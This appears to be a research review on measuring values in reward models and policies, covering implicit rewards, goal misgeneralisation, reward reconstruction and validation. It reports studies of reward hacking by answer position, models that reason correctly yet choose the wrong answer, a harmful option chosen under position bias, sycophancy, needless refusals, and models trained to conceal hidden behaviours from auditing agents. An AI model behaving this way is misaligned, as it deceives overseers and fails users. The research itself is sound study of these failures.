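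Some preferences can appear only in longer text. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model and identified six features that may raise a score without improving the answer, such as redundant elaboration, which a one-word answer can't contain, and polished or prestigious language. Conversely, a high score for the word "freedom" may have no effect on how a model ranks two explanations of a tax form.

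Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used complete answers to survey questions instead. Seven reward models scored every answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 1, then compared them with the shares of people in each of 60 demographic groups who gave each answer. The overall closeness of the match depended mainly on the model. The ranking of groups by closeness was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

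The training loss lets scores for different prompts shift independently, so normalising within each question avoids comparing raw scores across prompts. But the resulting shares depend on the size of the gaps between scores, not just their order. Scores of 2 and 1 become shares of 73 and 27 per cent, while scores of 6 and 3 become 95 and 5 per cent. Across Christian and colleagues' ten reward models, the variance of the scores ranged from under 0.001 to about 12. A model can therefore appear to have strong or weak preferences partly because of the scale of its scores.

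The consistent order of the groups may also arise without a shared bias. Elle reasons that if the models' preferences were independent, every group would do about equally well, but this need not be so. Suppose one group splits 50 to 50 on a question, another splits 90 to 10, and each reward model splits 80 to 20 in a random direction. The first group is always 30 points from the model. The second is 10 points away half the time and 70 points away the other half, or 40 on average. Over many questions, nearly every model would match the first group better, although the models' opinions were random. Elle did find that groups with more extreme political views tended to match less well. Shuffling each model's scores among the answers and repeating the analysis would show how much of the order arises this way.

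### What the starting model contributes

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers asked why the Gemma-based and Llama-based models differed. To link words to values, they used two dictionaries that psychologists compiled. One covers agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

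Ye and colleagues had criticised this kind of dictionary for ignoring context. The problem is smaller when the word is the entire response, but someone still has to decide which words belong on the list. The agency dictionary contains stems such as "win", with a wildcard for any ending. Accepting every ending would have counted "winter" and "wing" as words about personal achievement, so the researchers wrote out plausible completions by hand.

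They then ranked the words separately for each of 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Ranking removes differences in the units of the scores and any shift that affects all the scores for a prompt. When the question was positive, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was negative, as one would expect if they concern what the models treat as good. The difference in care also reversed, but the differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way under both kinds of question. A model that ranks authority words higher both as the best thing and as the worst may just score those words highly whatever the question.

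The finding about agency is a comparison between families of models. Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from two reward models trained by the same developer on the same comparisons, so the starting models were a likely cause. Christian and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assigned to these words as language models, both before and after post-training. They also trained their own reward models from each, using identical settings and data. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then remained steady.

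In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and the researchers judge that offsetting it takes roughly 100,000 or more. Two other results suggest that this isn't a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and the difference persisted at the largest amount of data. A large gap also remained between a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to write, and may have preserved its leanings too.

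A likely reason the lean towards agency persists is that annotators seldom compare "freedom" with "love" as complete answers. Their choices therefore constrain the scores for these words only indirectly, and the scores still reflect associations the network already had. If so, the lean is a real regularity in the reward model but a poor guide to what the annotators wanted.

### The reward implied by a policy

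A policy produces no scores, but one can calculate the reward that would account for it. Suppose training rewards each response y to a prompt x with r(x, y) and penalises the policy for drifting from a reference policy, usually its own starting point. The policy π then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

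π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = λ ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ ln Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the first formula shows that π* is the best policy. The average becomes λ ln Z(x) minus λ times the average of ln(π/π*) over π's responses. This second average is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

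The term with Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their order, and λ only sets the scale. Dropping both leaves the implicit reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. Christian and colleagues (2026) point out that one can calculate it for almost any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other.

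Suppose a policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The table compares this policy with two possible references, taking λ as 1 and leaving out the constant.

| | Policy | First reference | Implicit reward | Second reference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.7 | −0.15 |
| Second answer | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.56 | 0.3 | 0.29 |

The implicit reward favours the first answer when computed against the first reference and the second answer when computed against the second, although the policy is the same in both cases and gives the first answer more often. This can happen because the implicit reward measures change from the reference. Similarly, a smoker who has cut down from twenty cigarettes a day to ten still smokes more than someone who has gone from none to five.

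The implicit reward therefore describes a change from the reference. If the reference is the model from which training started, the implicit reward shows which answers training made more likely, so a value read from it should be attributed to the training. How closely it matches the reward the developer used depends on how closely training followed the formula. Researchers can check this by reconstructing known rewards from trained policies. The policy's own probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, show how likely it is to give users each answer. They also amount to an implicit reward, measured against a reference that treats all answers as equally likely.

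With Gemma as the reference and Llama as the policy, Christian and colleagues (2026) found "Freedom" at the top of the ranking for the greatest thing ever and "Love" at the bottom, apart from a formatting mark. Llama was not trained from Gemma, so the ranking compares two models and does not show the effect of any training. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the implicit reward is 6.9, even though neither model would use the token in practice. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. They chose this weighting after teaching a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority and checking which formulas recovered those words. The weighting makes the ranking more informative about visible differences, but the weighted numbers are no longer rewards that would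 turn one model into the other.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) used almost the same quantity to investigate training in *Diff Mining*. They subtracted a model's logits before fine-tuning from its logits afterwards, which gives the implicit reward for the next token up to a constant, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had boosted most often. In one test, they used a Llama model that other researchers had taught 52 false claims about what reward models like and then trained to hide them. On ordinary web text, the boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of the claims. One of these tokens was "chocolate", because one claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate.

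The list also included "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, but the claim behind it was that reward models penalise a certain feature in Kotlin code. The list shows which topics the training covered but not whether it treated them favourably. It also depends on the comparison text, since names of colours appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

Implicit rewards are also more sensitive to wording than the scores of an ordinary reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models on the same comparisons. The implicit ones were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, though they did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to implicit rewards' dependence on the specific tokens in a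 response. Raising the implicit reward of one sentence may not change the reward of another with the same meaning, or may even lower it. A researcher who reads a value from implicit rewards should therefore test it on paraphrases.

### Judgments and values

Another experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that a model can rank a response highly without being disposed to produce it. They trained a language model on route puzzles, which require visiting every point on a network once and returning to the start. On new puzzles, its implicit reward was higher for the correct route than for an incorrect one 99.3 per cent of the time, but the model never wrote a correct route itself. Its probability of producing the correct route had risen relative to the reference model but was still tiny.

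An ordinary reward model is even further from action because it doesn't generate text. Someone who thinks desires must steer behaviour will say that it has no values and only encodes a judgment, as a marking scheme encodes an examiner's standards. An interpretationist might point to systems in which a policy generates many candidate responses and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. Such a system does make choices that follow the scores exactly, but the values would then belong to the combination of policy, reward model and selection rule. "Judgment" seems the better word for what the reward model alone encodes, and it also fits the results on negative questions.

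The judgment can still shape a policy, and if training reaches the optimum, the formula for the best policy gives the size of the effect. Suppose the reference answers "love" 70 per cent of the time and "freedom" 30 per cent, and a reward model scores "freedom" higher by 0.5. With the penalty strength λ at 0.5, the odds of "freedom" rise by a factor of e, and its share rises to 54 per cent. With λ at 5, its share rises only to 32 per cent. Elle states that reward models with the same rankings will produce the same trained policies, but in this example the policy also depends on the size of the score gap and the strength of the penalty.

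Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested whether a reward model's biases reach the policy trained on it. They changed only the reward model's final coefficients, so that its scores depended less on features such as length and flattery. They then trained each of two policies twice, once with the original scores and once with the edited ones, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the results.

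| Policy | Measure | Before training | Original reward model | Edited reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Unnecessary verbosity | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unnecessary verbosity | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Both policies became wordier and more sycophantic under the original reward model, and the edit reversed most or all of the change without lowering the quality of their responses. Because the edit was the only difference between the runs, this is good evidence that a reward model's biases can pass to the policy, although the differences in sycophancy are small and were measured by only one judge.

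Training has many chances to reward length and flattery because they can appear in almost any response. It has fewer chances to reward a lean towards agency. Christian and colleagues (2026) expect this lean to carry over to policies too, but they infer this from the highest-scoring words and did not test it by training policies on the reward models.

A test of whether a reward model passes its lean to a policy would have to account for any lean the policy already had. A policy built on Llama and trained with a Llama-based reward model might favour freedom because of its own pretraining, the reward model's, or both. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns of a related problem with style, in which a policy gets inflated scores because its reward model favours the phrasing of their shared family. Training Gemma and Llama policies with a reward model from each family, four combinations in all,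 would separate the two influences. If the reward model passes on its lean, both policies should favour agency more when trained with the Llama-based reward model than with the Gemma-based one.

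## Tests in which the training objective is known

Most tests of a model's values compare the results of two methods, such as a ranking from forced choices and a ranking from written answers. If the results disagree, the comparison cannot show which is wrong. Researchers who train a system themselves have an independent record of the reward they chose or the examples they wrote, so they can check whether a method finds the value they tried to instill.

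A policy may not adopt the objective it was trained on. If a method attributes a different value to the policy, either the method is wrong or the training failed to instil the objective. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to observe the policy in situations where the training objective and the other value would lead to different behaviour.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned a reward, but an agent that always went right would also reach it. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The paper calls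 this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the training objective.

Counting coins alone could easily hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, so the agent's score is weak evidence of an interest in coins. With so many levels, the gap is not due to chance, but the trained agent was probably also better at avoiding monsters and holes, which could explain it. Watching the agent play was more informative, because it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's own training method, though these figures are for the standard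 agent.

The agent might have been heading for the wall that had always been next to the coin, rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued right. Yet the agent's critic, a component that predicts future reward and helps to train the policy, made its highest predictions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A researcher inferring the agent's goal would therefore have named the coin based on the training reward, the wall based on the critic, and going right based on the behaviour.

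An agent that scores low on the training objective in a new situation may be pursuing a different goal, or it may be incompetent there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes between these explanations in mazes by also scoring agents on the suspected rival goal, which the researchers never used in training. The agents did well where the two goals coincided. Where the goals differed, they did well on the rival goal whenever they did badly on the training objective, which incompetence would not explain. The method works only if researchers think of the right rival goal.

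A little variety in training sometimes fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins wherever they were placed. But agents trained to find cheese near the corner of a maze kept relying on the corner until the cheese's position in training had varied over quite a large area.

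Knowing the reward may not settle what the right goal would be. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training reward had never distinguished between yellow things and lines, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

### The same problem in language models

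In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by picking A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and it chose A on 94 per cent of problems, up from 26 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate after the same training, so the reward alone did not determine what a model learned.

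Some models still worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, an automatic comparison of numbers found this in 19 per cent of answers, while another language model acting as judge found it in 66 per cent. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were far higher than the 0 and 6 per cent found for the same model trained on shuffled answers.

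Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the harmful option in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. This pattern came from training on position, since the same model almost never chose harm before that training. Averaging the two orders would hide the cause, because the resulting 42 per cent looks like near-indifference. The test used only one prompt, and the effect was this strong only in the most susceptible model.

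Training on shuffled answers only partly removed the habit of choosing A. In two of the three training runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84 per cent of questions from other subjects after 200 further steps.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained two rival policies into a small Gemma model by teaching it to answer questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt is labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labelled "Distribution: B", while "Bob" does the opposite. At first, the model played each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions with label A only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The fall occurred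 because the model was now playing Alice almost every time, not because it had lost the knowledge.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which a trained system is a mixture of fixed policies and training changes only their weights. Each policy has a score η, and its weight w is proportional to e^η. If a policy earns an average reward r and the whole mixture earns R, training changes the policy's score at the rate

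w(r − R).

Suppose two policies each earn a reward of 1 and have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and a third earns nothing and has a weight of 0.2. The mixture then earns 0.8. The first policy's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the gap between them widens although both earn the same reward. If CoinRun agents worked like this, training would favour whichever of "reach the coin" and "go right" started with more weight. Real training, however, also changes the policies themselves. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the failure into their model, so their experiment shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

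### Reconstructing a known reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a trained policy. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models, Pythia 70M and 410M. They first trained the models with a known reward, which was higher when a classifier judged the text less toxic. They then reconstructed it with a maximum-margin method, which looks for a reward that scores the trained model's non-toxic responses as far as possible above toxic responses from before that training. The reconstructed reward was a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations, and fitting it included an extra penalty whenever a toxic response scored higher than a non-toxic one.

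The reconstructed rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger. Both did slightly better than the known reward itself, so a perfect copy of the known reward would have scored slightly lower than either reconstruction. Accuracy here measures how well a reward detects toxicity rather than how closely it matches the reward used in training.

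It is also unclear how much the method learned from the policies' own behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues say they wanted to learn from perfect demonstrations, and describe drawing examples from a pool of 1,500 toxic and non-toxic sentences, the same size as their labelled training set. If these were the labelled sentences, the method could have learned to recognise toxicity without learning anything about the policies. In a simpler experiment that did use examples from the models, the reconstructed ordering of sentences had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the correct one.

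Joselowitz and colleagues also found that different rewards fitted about equally well. They saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward during training. Eight scored above 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but some of these mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. Part of this difference may have no effect on the best policy, since subtracting a constant from every score can turn a reward for clean text into a penalty for toxic text without changing which policy is best. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that the alternatives reflect the variety of human preferences. But all eight came from one training run and differ because they were saved at different times, so there is no reason to think that each corresponds to a different group of people.

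Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared the reconstruction with the known reward directly. They trained Llama-2-7B with each of five known reward models. For each prompt, their method takes one response from the trained policy and four from the model before training, and learns to tell which is which. The predicted probability that response i came from the trained policy is

e^(R_i) / (e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_5)),

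where R_i is the score of response i. The scores that do this best are the trained policy's implicit rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, but here a separate network produces them, and researchers can take it apart.

| Test of the reconstructed reward | Range over the five reward models |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the known reward | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Pairs of responses put in the same order | 83.8% to 87.8% |
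| Overlap between the two rewards' top-scoring tenths | 88.9% to 93.2% |
| How often a new policy trained on it beat the original, with GPT-4 as judge | 45.8% to 49.2% |

The paper's summary gives the correlation as 0.89, but this is the highest of the five results, and the average is about 0.86. These results are still much better evidence of reconstruction than the toxicity accuracies, because they compare the two rewards on the same responses.

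The last row is weak evidence that the reconstructed reward is right, because one can copy the policy's behaviour about as well without building a separate reward model. In a separate comparison, the model scored 2.15 on the known reward before training, and the original policy scored 4.55. A policy trained on the reconstructed reward scored 4.41, recovering 94 per cent of the improvement. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy directly on pairs of responses, scored 4.52. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards could produce the same policy, and they aim only for one that explains how training changed the model's behaviour.

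They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations using a small number of active features, to write each reward score as a sum of contributions from these features. In a model that had learned to write at length, they found 22 suspicious features, for things like restating a point and adding needless caveats. In a model that had become too cautious, retraining with a penalty on the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour. However, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of a problem to find the features, so it would not reveal a goal that nobody suspected.

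High predictive accuracy does not show that the policy adopted the training reward. On a CoinRun agent's training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" would both predict its behaviour perfectly. On levels with the coin elsewhere, a good method should recover "go right", which disagrees with the training reward. A lower correlation with the training reward could therefore mean that the method succeeded. Similarly, Beigi and colleagues' two rewards disagree on an average of one pair in seven. The method may be wrong about these pairs, or the policy may have learned something slightly different from its reward model. Checking which response the policy favours in these pairs would help to decide between the two explanations, especially for kinds of prompt absent from its training.

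### When the model is the interpreter

Language models also have to infer what other people value. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the model reads about an imaginary user's past choices and predicts the next one. The researchers know which preference they built into those choices, but it is the user's preference, not the model's.

In each set of examples, the user always chose an option that combined one value with one surface feature. For instance, the user might choose AI tools that avoid harm and write formally over tools that promote justice and write informally. The test question then swapped the styles, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose the tool that avoids harm but writes informally or the one that promotes justice but writes formally. The values included moral duties, such as keeping promises, and five of Schwartz's values.

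Nine models predicted the choice that matched the value in only 30 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The rate barely changed with more examples, from 31 per cent after five to 30 per cent after forty. Asking the models to reason first lowered it to 25 per cent. The rate also varied by value, from well below average for keeping promises to 51 per cent for tradition.

The questions concern what someone else will choose, so the answers don't show that the models themselves have shallow values. It also isn't clear that the models' predictions were wrong, because the user's past choices fit a taste for formal writing exactly as well as a concern about harm. Any prediction therefore has to draw on normative assumptions about what people usually care about. Ashkinaze and colleagues agree that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one. In their check of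 the materials, people predicted the intended choice 91 per cent of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred and did not have to infer it from ambiguous choices.

In another version of the test, the rate rose only to 33 per cent even though the instructions told the models to go by the underlying value. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the examples. When a language model is used to label the values in another model's text, its labels may therefore follow style if style and values are correlated.

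### What an adequate validation needs

A planted value should be one that the model would not have anyway. If researchers train a model to be honest and a questionnaire then finds honesty, the questionnaire may only have picked up what the model already tended to say. Random preferences avoid this. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of fictional characters, each of whom gave randomly chosen weights to the attributes of the options. Someone choosing a flat, for example, might care a great deal about light, a little about size and not at all about the view. The researchers then estimated the weights in two ways:

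| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights estimated from choices against planted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model reported against weights estimated from its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The first row shows that fitting weights to choices can recover a planted preference when the choice rule matches the way the researchers planted it. The second shows that the models could partly describe what they had learned. Models without the training gave reports almost unrelated to the learned weights, so the trained models were not just guessing what such a character would want. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the same design and scores self-reports against the model's choices, even if those choices do not match the training target, which is a sensible way to handle the possibility that training failed. However, this method still relies on the choices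 as the standard, and the preferences in both studies belong to fictional characters, so they resemble the persona profiles that Abels and colleagues used in their games.

The training should also leave at least one rival explanation open, or the test will be too easy. Suppose researchers reward an assistant for frank reviews of novels, and every author in training has asked for frankness. The assistant could be learning to be honest or to give authors what they want. The researchers could train two comparison models that also review novels for authors who hope for praise, rewarding one for staying frank with those authors and the other for praising them. The comparison models' goals are not certain either, but neither model's rewards fit both explanations. If a method cannot distinguish these two models, its results for the first assistant are weak evidence of what that assistant learned.

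Researchers would then need to apply several instruments, such as forced choices, free writing and an internal probe, to all three models. They would also need to test the models outside book reviews, perhaps on medical advice to a patient who hopes for reassurance. If the first assistant appeared honest in the forced choices but then falsely reassured the patient, the researchers would know that forced choices had failed to predict the behaviour that mattered.

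None of these studies does all of this. Mishra and colleagues matched two explanations in training, examined both reasoning and answers, and tested the models on other subjects. But they planted a habit of choosing A, which hardly counts as a value. The studies with random weights planted real preferences and used two instruments, but applied both to the same kind of choice as in training.

How researchers plant a value may also affect whether a test finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with hidden behaviours and an AI agent that tries to discover them. The agent succeeded more often with models that had learned their behaviour from documents written for the purpose than with models that had learned it from demonstrations. It did worse when further training had taught the models more effectively not to confess. Tools that worked well on their own often did not help the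 agent. A method that finds values planted in one way may therefore miss the same values acquired in another, including through ordinary training, where nobody has a record of what to look for.
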